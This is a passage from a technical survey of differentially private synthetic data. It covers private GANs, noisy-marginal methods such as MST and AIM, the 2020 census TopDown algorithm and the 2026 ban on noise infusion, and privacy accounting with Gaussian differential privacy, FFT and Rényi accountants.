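A generator can improve only while the discriminator can tell real from fake. In an ordinary GAN trained on MNIST with one discriminator step per generator step, the discriminator was right about 60% of the time. When its gradients were clipped and noised, its accuracy immediately fell to 50%, no better than chance, and stayed there. The generator's own updates have no added noise, so it kept changing at full speed without useful feedback.

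The usual result is mode collapse, in which the generator repeatedly produces a few kinds of record. With ten discriminator steps per generator step, the images were best after 50,000 discriminator steps, at an ε of about 2.85. By 150,000 steps, many of the 6s and 7s were slight variations of the same image, so the extra training had used more of the privacy budget and made the data worse. In a hospital's synthetic table, the equivalent would be many near-identical patients and no rare diagnoses. Stopping early would help, but finding the best moment means comparing the output with real records, which also uses some of the privacy budget.

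Bie and colleagues let the discriminator take more steps before each generator step. Their privacy budget of ε = 10 allowed 450,000 discriminator steps. With one discriminator step per generator step, a classifier trained on the synthetic digits recognized 40.3% of real ones. With fifty, it recognized 93.0%. The privacy loss was the same because the number of discriminator steps had not changed, while the number of generator steps fell from 450,000 to 9,000. With 200 discriminator steps per generator step, the budget ran out before the generator had learned enough.

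Kunar and colleagues warn that extra discriminator steps use up the privacy budget faster, which is true if the generator must take a fixed number of steps. Bie and colleagues instead fixed the number of discriminator steps and found that the generator needs far fewer steps than people had assumed.

Lowering the noise helps less than taking more discriminator steps per generator step. With only one discriminator step, the best accuracy from lowering the noise was 57.5%, at σ = 0.45, and at σ = 0.4 the privacy budget allowed only 360 steps. Without privacy, taking ten discriminator steps per generator step instead of one lowered accuracy from 97.0% to 91.3%.

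The best ratio varied with the dataset and the noise, and searching for it on private data would use up more of the privacy budget. Bie and colleagues therefore also tried an automatic rule that raises the ratio whenever the discriminator's accuracy on fake records falls below a threshold. Testing on fake records uses none of the budget. They got their best results by combining this rule with larger batches. The table shows the accuracy on real images of classifiers trained on synthetic ones. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

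| Generator | MNIST, ε = 10 | MNIST, ε = 1 | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 10 | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPGAN, best earlier report | 80.1% | 40.4% | 61.0% | 10.5% |
| PATE-GAN | 66.7% | 41.7% | 62.2% | 42.2% |
| Best other private GAN | 80.9% | 71.2% | 70.6% | 64.8% |
| DPGAN, retuned by Bie and colleagues | 95.1% | 81.3% | 74.7% | 69.1% |
| DPDM (diffusion model) | 97.3% | 95.3% | 84.9% | 79.4% |
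| GAN without privacy | 97.0% | 97.0% | 79.5% | 79.5% |

The earlier figures come from other papers that used different classifiers and accountants, so small gaps mean little. But the gap between 40% and 81% for the same basic method at ε = 1 is too large to dismiss, and earlier comparisons that used DPGAN as a baseline probably underrated it. A diffusion model trained with DP-SGD did better in every column, and at ε = 10 on Fashion-MNIST it beat the GAN trained without privacy.

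### Private GANs for tables

GANs have stayed in use longer for tables. The open-source library synthcity includes PATE-GAN as a plugin, and researchers have built private versions of CTGAN, a GAN designed for tables that mix numbers and categories. DP-CTGAN trains the discriminator with DP-SGD, and PATE-CTGAN uses voting teachers. *Evaluating the Fairness Impact of Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2022) tested both and found them sensitive to their settings and hard to train across datasets, so a publisher may have to use much of the privacy budget on tuning.

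In *PATE-TabTransGAN* (May 2026), Youssef and Woźniak replaced PATE-GAN's student with a Transformer, which can relate every column of a row to every other, and switched to Gaussian noise and a Rényi accountant. The table shows the average AUROC of five classifiers trained on synthetic rows and tested on real ones. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

| Dataset | Rows | ε | DPGAN | PATE-GAN | DP-CTGAN | PATE-TabTransGAN |
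|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 48,842 | 3 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Cardio | 70,000 | 2 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Cervical | 858 | 2 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Breast | 286 | 4 | 0.37 | not reported | 0.66 | 0.75 |

At these budgets, DPGAN and PATE-GAN tables were almost useless for prediction. The newer model's lead is less certain, because Youssef and Woźniak copied the other models' scores from an earlier study instead of rerunning them. When they retrained the classifiers with the two income classes swapped, their model's AUROC on Adult fell from 0.65 to 0.57, a drop more than half the size of its lead. Swapping the classes should not affect AUROC, so they attribute the drop to variation between training runs.

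The privacy guarantee has a weakness that Papernot and colleagues identified in 2016. The program stops when an ε calculated from the private votes reaches its target, and it adds no noise to that running total. The number of completed rounds therefore depends on the real records in a way that the reported ε does not account for.

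## 2018 to 2026: synthetic tables from noisy counts

A private GAN learns the relationships between columns over thousands of noisy training steps. A more direct method for tables is to count how often values occur together, add noise to the counts, and construct rows that match the noisy counts. MWEM already worked this way, and later versions of the method handle far more columns. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, such methods still dominate private synthesis of tables.

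The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran two contests for private synthetic data in 2018 and 2019. The first judged only written concepts, and a proposal for a private GAN won, according to *DPSyn* (2021). The second required working code, and experts checked the privacy proofs and source code before the final scoring. *Winning the NIST Contest* (McKenna, Miklau and Sheldon, 2021) describes NIST-MST, which won the second contest's last round and uses no neural network.

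### Select, measure, generate

Entrants in the NIST contest developed their programs on Colorado's 1940 census records, a table of 661,000 people and 98 columns, and NIST scored the programs on another state's records. The columns allow about 5 × 10²⁰⁵ possible rows, so no program could store a weight for each. A good synthetic table had to match the real one on 100 three-column marginals chosen at random from 152,096, on the share of rows meeting each of 300 conditions that involved about ten columns each, and on the income inequality and gender wage gap in each city.

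NIST-MST and its successors work in three steps:

1. Select a set of small marginals that capture the main relationships in the table.
2. Measure each one with Gaussian noise.
3. Fit a model of the whole table to the noisy counts and generate rows from it.

The last step is post-processing, so only the first two can cost privacy.

Counts suit tables because each count is measured only once, whereas DP-SGD adds noise at every training step. Analysts also tend to ask about a few columns at a time, such as income by county, and can read the answers directly from small marginals. A few pixels, by contrast, reveal very little about a photograph.

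McKenna and colleagues illustrate the fitting step with 1,000 of the contest's records and three columns: sex, labour-force status and school attendance. They tabulated sex by labour force and labour force by school, and added noise with σ = 50 to each count, which is a lot for 1,000 people. The count of women in the labour force went from 23 to −21. The two noisy tables also gave different totals for people outside the labour force, 443 and 458.

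Their fitting program, Private-PGM, looks for the distribution whose marginals come closest to all the noisy counts, measured by the sum of squared differences. One of the best solutions is always a graphical model, which here means a distribution built from one small table per measured marginal. The program therefore adjusts only one number per measured cell, instead of one per possible row. After fitting, both tables show 437 people outside the labour force, and the −21 has become 0. The total error falls from 251 people to 213 in one table and from 295 to 272 in the other.

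The model can also estimate the sex-by-school table, which nobody measured. It assumes that sex and school attendance are unrelated among people with the same labour-force status. In the fitted model, 37% of people outside the labour force attend school, so 37% of women outside the labour force do too. The model's estimate for all women in school is 219, while the true number is 103. The same calculation with exact counts gives 126, so most of the error comes from the noise, not the assumption.

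To generate rows, the program picks a person's labour-force status, then a sex and a school entry that fit it. It rounds the model's counts because drawing at random would add more error. Rounding gave 437 people outside the labour force, while a random draw gave 468.

### Which counts to measure

PrivBayes, a forerunner from 2014, arranges the columns in a network where each column depends on at most a few others. It chooses those others with the exponential mechanism, favouring ones that carry a lot of information about the column. The original version added Laplace noise to the resulting marginals and sampled from them directly, without making the noisy counts consistent with each other.

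The rules of the NIST contest treated the Colorado file as public, so NIST-MST could use it to choose marginals without using any of the privacy budget. Few hospitals have such a file, so McKenna and colleagues wrote a general version, MST, that uses part of the budget to make the choice. MST measures each column by itself, then privately chooses the most strongly related pairs that link all the columns in a tree. With 15 columns, the tree has 14 pairs. Because a tree has treewidth 1, the fitting is fast and avoids the worst-case hardness of matching all pairs. However, MST can miss relationships outside the tree.

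AIM (2022) chooses marginals one at a time, as MWEM chooses queries, and can include marginals of three or more columns. It scores each marginal by the model's present error on it minus the error that measuring it would introduce, weighted by how important the publisher considers the marginal. For a marginal with 500 cells and σ = 26.5, the noise would add up to about 10,600 people across the cells, so AIM gives it a low score unless the model's present error is larger.

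### Splitting the budget

These programs rely on Rényi accounting or zCDP. Under zCDP, each marginal measured with noise σ adds 1/(2σ²) to the total ρ.

Suppose a hospital has a table with 15 columns and a total budget of ρ = 0.02, which corresponds to ε = 0.98 at δ = 0.00001. It could divide the budget like this:

| Step | Share of ρ | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Count each column | 0.005 | 15 marginals with σ = 39 |
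| Choose the pairs | 0.005 | 14 private choices with ε = 0.053 each |
| Count the chosen pairs | 0.010 | 14 marginals with σ = 26.5 |

Choosing the pairs uses little of the privacy budget because an exponential mechanism with parameter ε adds only ε²/8 to ρ, a quarter of the general figure for a pure ε guarantee. If the hospital skipped this step and used the whole budget to measure all 105 pairs, σ would be 51. With 98 columns, the same split gives σ = 70 for the 97 pairs of a tree, compared with 345 for all 4,753 pairs.

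The hospital can also measure some tables more accurately than others. If it gives the age-by-diagnosis marginal twice the weight of each of the other 13, the noise on that marginal falls from 26.5 to 14.6 and the noise on the others rises to 29.2. McKenna and colleagues note that better accounting for Gaussian noise, which appeared after the contest, would have lowered NIST-MST's σ by another 10 to 20%.

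### Comparisons with other generators

In *dpmm*, Mahiou, Dizche and colleagues (2025) conclude that MST and AIM, and to some extent PrivBayes, consistently combine strong privacy with useful data, especially on fairly small datasets with fewer than 32 columns. They draw on earlier benchmarks, including a 2024 comparison with deep generators. Their own experiments compare marginal methods with one another on the standard Wine dataset. MST and AIM beat an updated PrivBayes, and AIM was slightly ahead of MST when ε was above 0.5.

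The code also made a large difference. At ε = 1, their versions scored 147% higher on average than those in two other libraries, OpenDP and synthcity. They credit better preprocessing, which includes how a program divides a numerical column such as income into ranges before counting.

Benchmarks that score a synthetic table on its one- and two-column marginals favour methods that measure those same marginals. Suppose a hospital table has columns for drug A, drug B and a side effect, and patients have the side effect exactly when they take one drug but not the other. If half the patients take each drug, independently of the other, then half of those on drug A have the side effect, as do half of those not on it, and the same holds for drug B. Every pair of columns looks unrelated and the rule appears only in the three-column marginal, so a method that fits a tree of pairs would assign side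 effects at random.

Tran, Backurs and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 4*, designed Tab-PE for such high-order correlations. The program starts with random rows, makes small variations of them, privately scores how well they match the real data, keeps the best and repeats. It extends Private Evolution, a method for images and text that needs a large pretrained model, but replaces that model with simple rules for changing a row. On datasets with high-order correlations, classifiers trained on its output were up to 10% more accurate than those trained on the output of AIM, the strongest earlier method in these tests, and Tab-PE ran 28 times faster. It needs no graphics processors and finishes in seconds.

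### Artificial records for the 2020 census

The largest use of noisy counts to make artificial records is the 2020 US census. From 1990 to 2010, the Census Bureau protected its tables mainly by swapping the records of similar households in different places. Internal tests then showed that someone could re-identify more than 52 million people in the 2010 census by linking its records to commercial data, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026).

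*The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) describes the replacement. For the data that states use to draw voting districts, the program estimates how many people in each of 5.9 million census blocks fall into each of 2,016 combinations of race, Hispanic origin, voting age and type of residence. That makes 11.9 billion counts, or about 36 per resident, so nearly all the true counts are zero.

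TopDown adds whole-number Gaussian noise to counts at every geographic level. It first fits a table for the whole country, then divides the people in it among the states, and continues through counties, tracts and block groups down to blocks. The counts at each level must agree with those already fixed above it (*Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*, 2022). Adding up noisy block counts to get totals for larger areas would produce large errors. If a county has 1,000 blocks and each count has noise of σ = 10, the sum is typically off by about 316, whereas a direct measurement of the county is off by about 10.

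Finally, the program writes one artificial record per person, because the Bureau's existing software makes its tables from individual records. *Census TopDown* (2022) calls the result a synthetic dataset.

The redistricting data used a budget of ρ = 2.63. In June 2021 the Census Bureau announced a total ε of 19.61 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, with 17.14 for person records and 2.47 for housing-unit records. Adding the two ε values overstates the total, and converting ρ = 2.63 directly with Bun and Steinke's formula gives about 18.2. Both figures are too large to be a useful guide to the odds of an attack. Abowd and colleagues warn that any single (ε, δ) pair gives a very incomplete picture of what ρ guarantees. A single Gaussian release with the same ρ would let an attacker who knows everyone else's record reach a true positive rate of about 49% at a false positive rate of 1%.

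The guarantee also does not cover some counts that the Bureau published exactly. These are the total population of each state, which determines its seats in the House of Representatives, and, for each block, the number of housing units and the number and type of occupied group residences, such as prisons and dormitories. Abowd and colleagues describe this as infinite privacy loss for those figures, and the published ε does not include it.

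### Errors in small places

The noise has an average of zero, but converting the noisy counts to whole, nonnegative numbers can introduce bias. Suppose 1,000 blocks in a county have no members of a small ethnic group, and the noise has σ = 2. Setting the negative counts to zero leaves an average of 0.8 people per block, or 800 people who do not exist. Because the county's total is already fixed, the program has to subtract them from blocks where members of the group do live. TopDown's fitting is more elaborate, but Abowd and colleagues call this kind of bias its hardest implementation challenge.

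People who draw voting districts need accurate block counts by race, while the Bureau's yearly population estimates need accurate county counts by age. Any ρ allocated to one is unavailable to the other, so the Bureau's policy committee had to decide how to divide the budget.

Early test versions alarmed many users. Researchers at Harvard reported in 2021 that the errors in a test file were biased, depending on an area's racial and partisan make-up, and could distort the analysis of gerrymandering. *Census TopDown*, however, suggested from tests on reconstructed records for Texas that states could still draw districts of nearly equal population and detect racially polarized voting. Alabama sued in March 2021 to block the method, but the case was dropped, and states drew their maps from the noisy data.

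The older methods also introduced errors, but the Bureau kept the details of swapping secret, so outsiders could not calculate how large those errors were. With TopDown, the Bureau could publish the code and the noise distribution without weakening the privacy guarantee.

### The 2026 ban on noise

On June 4, 2026, the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, ended this approach for future statistics. Its order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), applies to the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis and requires that "noise infusion shall not be used for any statistical product." The preferred protection is now "coarsening", such as rounding or grouping ages into wider ranges, and the agencies may withhold figures only as a last resort.

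The order defines noise infusion as adding random values to entries in a dataset. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data. It therefore rules out new products of the kind Rubin and Reiter proposed, as well as differentially private ones. It does not affect data the Bureau has already published, including the 2020 census. Outside researchers who work with the Bureau's confidential records may still use other methods in their own reports.

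The order names accuracy and objectivity as the department's primary objective but gives no evidence of how much error noise had caused. Kristen Eichamer, a spokesperson, told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the department's statistics, but she did not respond when asked for examples, according to *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), an NPR story published by Michigan Public. The Census Bureau describes the change as a positive shift that addresses complaints about accuracy.

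John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, who led the adoption of differential privacy, told NPR that the redistricting data for the 2030 census would need a complete redesign. He expects coarsening to cut the detail drastically and make the data unusable for most political mapmakers. Beth Jarosz of Georgetown University warned that the Bureau might be unable to publish data for counties with only a few hundred people, and objected that outside experts and the public had no chance to comment. In August, Bureau officials conceded that the ban would make some data impossible to publish, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*.

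The other concern is privacy, because an attacker with enough exact tables, even coarse ones, can reconstruct records. Withholding figures can also fail as soon as someone learns one more number. Suppose a county publishes a total of 20 for some group and a count of 12 for one of its three towns, and withholds the other two. Anyone who knows that one of those towns has 3 can work out that the other has 5. *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products" (DAO 216-26)* (2026), from the data users' association APDU, predicts less privacy, less usable data or both. The outcome depends on how much detail the Bureau gives up, since it can keep the privacy risk low by publishing much less.

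The first effect came in August, when the Bureau postponed the 2025 results of the American Community Survey, its large yearly household survey, without giving a new date. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organizations, wrote to the Commerce Secretary in September to ask for a prompt release.

The results came out on October 29, about seven weeks later than usual. CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) compared a sample of tables with those of the previous four years and found no conclusive evidence of lost detail. But these estimates mainly cover areas with at least 65,000 residents, where the risk of exposing someone is lowest, and the Bureau plans to finish moving the survey to new methods only by 2029.

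The survey's five-year estimates, which extend to small towns and neighbourhoods, will be a harder test. On December 4 the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working towards publishing them in January 2027. It expects to release trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 for public comment.

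## 2019 to 2026: tracking the whole distribution of privacy loss

Marginal methods and most private GANs add up their privacy loss with Rényi divergences or zCDP, then convert the total to an (ε, δ) pair. The conversion overstates ε. For the hospital's 100 counts at δ = 0.00001, the simple conversion gives 2.52, while the exact value is 1.99. Since 2019 researchers have built lossless accountants, which keep the whole distribution of the privacy loss and convert it without overstating ε. The calculation starts from a worst-case pair of output distributions, and choosing that pair has proved harder than doing the arithmetic.

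### The hockey-stick divergence

The definition of (ε, δ)-differential privacy covers every set S of outputs, but for any two datasets only one set matters. Let P and Q be the output distributions on two adjacent datasets. The definition requires P(S) − e^ε × Q(S) to be at most δ. Each output y in S contributes P(y) − e^ε × Q(y) to this difference, so the difference is largest when S contains exactly the outputs with a positive contribution. Writing γ for e^ε, the largest value is

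H_γ(P‖Q) = Σ_y max(P(y) − γQ(y), 0),

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous outputs. This is the hockey-stick divergence. The name comes from the graph of max(x − γ, 0), which is flat up to γ and then rises in a straight line. A mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private exactly when this divergence, at γ = e^ε, is at most δ for all adjacent datasets in both directions.

In Warner's survey, a "yes" has probability 0.75 under one true answer and 0.25 under the other. At ε = 0.69, γ is 2, and a "yes" contributes 0.75 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.25 to δ. A "no" contributes nothing, because 0.25 − 2 × 0.75 is negative. The procedure therefore satisfies the definition with ε = 0.69 and δ = 0.25, the smallest δ possible at this ε.

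The divergences at all values of γ give the curve of the smallest δ for each ε. Theorists have described this curve in several equivalent ways, each of which makes a different calculation easy.

### The errors of an attacker

*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) describes the curve through a statistical test in which an attacker sees the output and decides whether Ana's record was in the data. A mechanism is f-differentially private if, for every pair of adjacent datasets, any attack with false positive rate α has a false negative rate of at least f(α).

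An (ε, δ) guarantee sets a limit made of straight lines, the largest of 0, 1 − δ − e^ε × α and e^−ε × (1 − δ − α), where α is the false positive rate. The limit for a real mechanism is usually a smooth curve above these lines, and the lines for each (ε, δ) pair touch it at only two points. Blackwell proved that if one pair of distributions is at least as easy to tell apart as another at every false positive rate, some randomized computation turns the first pair into the second. The curve f therefore contains everything about the pair that matters for privacy, while Rényi divergences do not.

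Gaussian differential privacy uses the curve for two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means μ apart:

f(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. A Gaussian release with sensitivity Δ has μ = Δ/σ exactly. The table shows what the best attacker can achieve at different values of μ.

| μ | Lowest equal error rates | True positive rate at 1% false positives | ε at δ = 0.00001 |
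|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 3.4% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 31% | 9.2% | 4.4 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 75% | 16.7 |
| 6 | 0.1% | 99.99% | 43 |

Dong and colleagues consider 0.5 reasonably private, 1 borderline and 3 basically not private.

Under composition, the squares of the μ values add up. The k noisy numbers can be treated as a point in k-dimensional space, and Ana's record moves the centre of the noise by μ₁ along the first axis, μ₂ along the second and so on, a total distance of √(μ₁² + … + μ_k²). Gaussian noise has the same shape in every direction, so how well an attacker can detect her record depends only on that distance.

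Each of the hospital's counts has μ = 1/20 = 0.05, and 100 of them together have μ = √(100 × 0.0025) = 0.5. Setting Δ/σ to 0.5 in Balle and Wang's formula gives an exact ε of 1.99. To report ε = 2 using the simple conversion, the hospital would need σ = 25 instead of 20.

### A normal approximation for training

Dong and colleagues also proved a central limit theorem: many steps, each with a small privacy loss, combine to give a privacy loss close to that of a Gaussian release, whatever noise the steps use. Ten steps of pure differential privacy, each with ε = 0.32, come within 0.013 of the curve for μ = 1. *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) applies the idea to neural networks.

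For DP-SGD with Poisson sampling, the privacy loss of one step has a variance of about q²(exp(1/σ²) − 1), the same quantity that appeared in the moments accountant. Over T steps this gives

μ ≈ q√(T(exp(1/σ²) − 1)).

The 2016 run with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and 10,000 steps has μ ≈ 0.254, which corresponds to ε ≈ 0.94 at δ = 0.00001. The moments accountant gave 1.26, and the improved Rényi conversion lowers that to about 1.04. A publisher willing to accept ε = 1.26 could instead reduce σ from 4 to about 3.1, which cuts the noise added to every gradient by more than a fifth.

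But the approximation is not an upper bound, and with little noise and rare sampling it can make ε too small. With q = 0.001, σ = 0.8 and 10,000 steps, Ana's record enters only about ten lots, and each of those steps can reveal a lot about her. The total loss therefore has a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the approximation gives an ε of about 0.81, while numerical accounting gives 0.96.

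### Adding up distributions by Fourier transform

A numerical accountant computes the distribution of the total loss instead of approximating it. The losses of successive steps add up, so the distribution of the total is a convolution, which combines every possible loss at one step with every possible loss at the next. If Warner's respondents answer twice with fresh randomness, each answer has a loss of +1.1 or −1.1, and the total is +2.2 with probability 56.25%, 0 with probability 37.5% and −2.2 with probability 6.25%. Only the first total exceeds ε = 1.1, so δ is 0.5625 × (1 − e^(1.1 − 2.2)) = 0.375.

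Doing this directly for thousands of steps would be slow. Koskela, Jälkö and Honkela (2019), in *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT*, use the fast Fourier transform, an algorithm that rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. After the transform, convolving two distributions only requires multiplying matching entries. For DP-SGD their accountant works as follows:

1. Compute the privacy loss at each noisy output t, which is ln(1 − q + q × exp((2t − 1)/2σ²)) with the clipping norm as the unit.
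2. Put the probabilities of the losses on a grid of equally spaced values between −B and B.
3. Transform the list and raise every entry to the power T, the number of steps.
4. Transform back to get the distribution of the total loss.
5. Add up (1 − e^(ε − s)) times the probability of s over all total losses s above ε. The result is δ.

To find ε for a given δ, the program adjusts ε and repeats the last step. If the hospital also releases noisy counts, the program multiplies by their transforms before transforming back.

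The grid introduces three errors. It leaves out losses beyond B, it rounds the others, and it wraps around, so a total that runs off one end reappears at the other. Koskela and colleagues give bounds for these errors.

Keeping the rounding error small made the early accountants slow on long runs. If the rounding errors all pointed the same way, the total after 10,000 steps would be 10,000 times the error of one step. Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2024), in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, whose algorithm first appeared in 2021, shift the rounded losses so that their average matches the true average. The errors then largely cancel, and the total grows with √T instead of T, where T is the number of steps. This allows a grid about 100 times coarser for 10,000 steps. The grid can also cover a shorter range, and the two changes together cut time and memory by a factor of about T. In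 their tests, an earlier program became unstable beyond 2,000 steps.

Their program returns an upper and a lower bound on ε, so the publisher can see how much error remains. In a plot for q = 0.001, σ = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁷, the two bounds nearly coincide, while Rényi accounting gives a much higher ε and the normal approximation a much lower one. The program does not accept a δ of 10⁻¹⁰ or less, because standard floating-point arithmetic becomes unreliable at such small values.

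### Dominating pairs

These calculations all assume that the publisher knows which two output distributions to compare. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) names identifying this pair as the main challenge for accountants that use the Fourier transform.

Zhu, Dong and Wang introduced the standard tool, the dominating pair, in 2022. Two distributions P and Q are a dominating pair for a mechanism if, for every γ ≥ 0, the hockey-stick divergence H_γ(P‖Q) is at least as large as the divergence between the mechanism's output distributions on any two adjacent datasets. P and Q need not be the output distributions on any real dataset. If P and Q dominate each of T steps, then the distributions of T independent draws from P and T independent draws from Q dominate the T steps together, even when each step depends on earlier outputs.

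The condition must also hold for γ below 1, even though nobody reports the corresponding negative ε. When steps combine, a negative loss at one step can occur with a large positive loss at another, and the total depends on both.

*Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues, 2025) shows what can go wrong without this care. Suppose a mechanism reports whether anyone in a random sample has some trait, and its answer is correct with probability 75%. Only Ana has the trait, and the sample includes her with probability 50%. Without Ana in the dataset, the mechanism answers "no" with probability 75%. With her, it answers "no" or "yes" with equal probability.

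For a single run, the worst case at every positive ε is to compare the data with Ana against the data without her. After two runs, the worst case depends on ε:

| ε | δ, with Ana against without | δ, without Ana against with |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 0.69 | 0.125 | 0.06 |

Software that assumes the worst case for a single run is also the worst case for repeated runs would underestimate δ as 0.17 at ε = 0.29. Running the whole calculation in both directions and taking the larger δ, as Google's library does, avoids this error. Lebeda and colleagues searched a wide range of settings for a similar failure with Gaussian noise and found none. They conjecture that the single-run worst case remains the worst when sampled Gaussian steps are repeated.

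### Fixed-size batches

Most accountants for DP-SGD assume Poisson sampling, where the number of records in a batch varies. Programmers often prefer fixed-size batches drawn without replacement, and many have used the Poisson calculation anyway.

Under Poisson sampling, Ana's record moves the sum of clipped gradients by at most C. In a fixed-size batch, her record replaces someone else's, so the sum can move by as much as 2C if the two gradients point in opposite directions. Lebeda and colleagues proved that fixed-size batches therefore need exactly twice as much noise to give the same guarantee for adding or removing one person.

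Without the extra noise, ε can be far larger than the publisher thinks. This comparison uses 10,000 steps, a sampling rate of 0.001 and σ = 0.8:

| δ | ε, Poisson sampling | ε, fixed-size batches |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 1.19 | 17.48 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.96 | 15.26 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.80 | 12.98 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.64 | 10.62 |

Doubling the sensitivity has the same effect as halving σ to 0.4. Including Ana in a batch can then shift the output by 2.5 standard deviations, and sampling protects her much less when a single appearance reveals so much. The two schemes differ far less at larger σ. Shuffled batches, which are usual in ordinary training, can also have a much larger ε than Poisson sampling.

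Adjacency by replacement is even harder. Koskela and colleagues had treated fixed-size and Poisson batches as equivalent in this case because a person's record has the same chance of being in either kind. But they considered only data in which everyone else's gradient is zero. Lebeda and colleagues showed that in the worst case, everyone else's gradient can point away from Ana's.

Gradients also change during training. Ana's gradient might oppose everyone else's at one step while her replacement's agrees with them, and the roles might reverse at the next. Over k steps there are k + 1 combinations to check, and nobody has proved that one of them is always the worst. Lebeda and colleagues therefore built a dominating pair by taking the larger of the two single-step divergences at each γ. This pair gives a valid but loose bound, and their lossless accountant did not generally beat Rényi accounting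 in this setting.

### A Rényi accountant that can win

*Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?* (Bok, 2026) turned that observation into a better method for fixed-size batches and adjacency by replacement. A lossless accountant needs a pair that is worst at every γ, which in this setting means combining two different pairs. A Rényi accountant needs only a pair that is worst at one order α, and it can use a different pair for each order.

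Each distribution in Bok's pair is a mixture. With probability 1 − p, where p is the batch size divided by the number of records, the batch leaves out the person who differs, and the output is noise around a common centre. With probability p, the centre moves to another point, one for Ana and another for her replacement. No two of these three points can be more than 2C apart. Bok proved that at each order the worst arrangement is an isosceles triangle whose two equal sides have length 2C. A triangle lies in a plane, so two dimensions are enough however many weights the network has. The program only has to search over the shape of the triangle. When p is small enough, the worst shape is equilateral.

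These are values of ε for p = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶:

| σ | Steps | Wang and colleagues' Rényi bound | Lossless accountant | Bok's Rényi accountant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 15.14 | 10.27 | 13.77 |
| 2 | 250 | 2.21 | 1.34 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 8.42 | 5.28 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 3.42 | 1.75 | 1.63 |
| 6 | 4,000 | 2.10 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 4,000 | 1.51 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The lossless accountant gives a tighter bound than Bok's at σ = 1 and in short runs, where the loss from converting Rényi divergences is large. Bok's is tighter in most longer runs with more noise. Its largest advantage at this δ was about 13%, and the advantage shrinks towards zero as σ grows.

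Both are much tighter than the older Rényi bound. With 4,000 steps and a target of ε = 2, either would let a publisher train with σ = 4, whereas the older bound requires σ above 6. Most of this reduction in noise comes from a tighter analysis of sampling. For large σ, Wang and colleagues' single-step divergence is about four times Bok's.

"Lossless" describes only the calculation after someone has chosen a pair, so Bok's result is consistent with the term. If both kinds of accountant start from the same pair, the lossless one always gives an ε at least as small. Here the lossless accountant starts from a more pessimistic pair, so its ε can be larger even though its calculation is exact. Both results are valid upper bounds on the same mechanism's ε, so a publisher can compute both and report the smaller.

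Neither is likely to be the exact value. Three gradients clipped to length C cannot all lie 2C apart, so no real data can produce Bok's equilateral triangle. If the conjecture of Lebeda and colleagues also holds for replacement, as they expect, a lossless accountant could use a single simple pair, the mixture against pure noise. Bok's search includes that pair, so the lossless ε would then be no larger than Bok's.

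### One Gaussian parameter instead of a pair

Most publishers still report one (ε, δ) pair, whichever accountant they use. Dong and colleagues call this form of guarantee "mis-parameterized" because no single pair can exactly describe the composition of several mechanisms. They consider μ easier to interpret, which is a reason to publish μ instead.

For the hospital's counts, ε = 2.0 alone allows a true positive rate of 7.4% at 1% false positives, while μ = 0.5 gives the true limit of 3.4%. If publishers reported μ, they would not have to choose a δ, so readers could compare two products directly. Adding a later release with μ = 1 would bring the total to μ = √(0.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.12.

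A strict μ must hold at every false positive rate, however small. A μ guarantee implies zCDP with ρ = μ²/2, and sampling does not lower ρ. The smallest strictly valid μ for the 2016 training run is therefore √10,000/4 = 25, although μ = 0.254 describes the run well except in extremely unlikely cases. A mechanism that publishes a row in full with some tiny probability has no finite μ.

A publisher who reports μ for DP-SGD must therefore state an error allowance with it. In the central limit theorem of Dong and colleagues, this allowance is a small amount γ by which both of the attacker's error rates may differ from the Gaussian curve. A numerical accountant can check how large the allowance needs to be for typical training settings.

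## 2022 to 2026: diffusion models, language models and public pretraining

Tighter accounting reduces the noise that private training needs, but the generator still has to learn despite what remains. GANs do this badly because noise on the discriminator upsets its balance with the generator. Since 2022, researchers have increasingly used generators trained without a discriminator and models pretrained on public data.

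### Learning to remove noise

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, the program adds Gaussian noise of random strength to a real image and feeds the result to a neural network, which predicts the clean image. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the original. If a pixel has brightness 0.8 and the noise changes it to 0.3, a prediction of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.04 for that pixel. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time.

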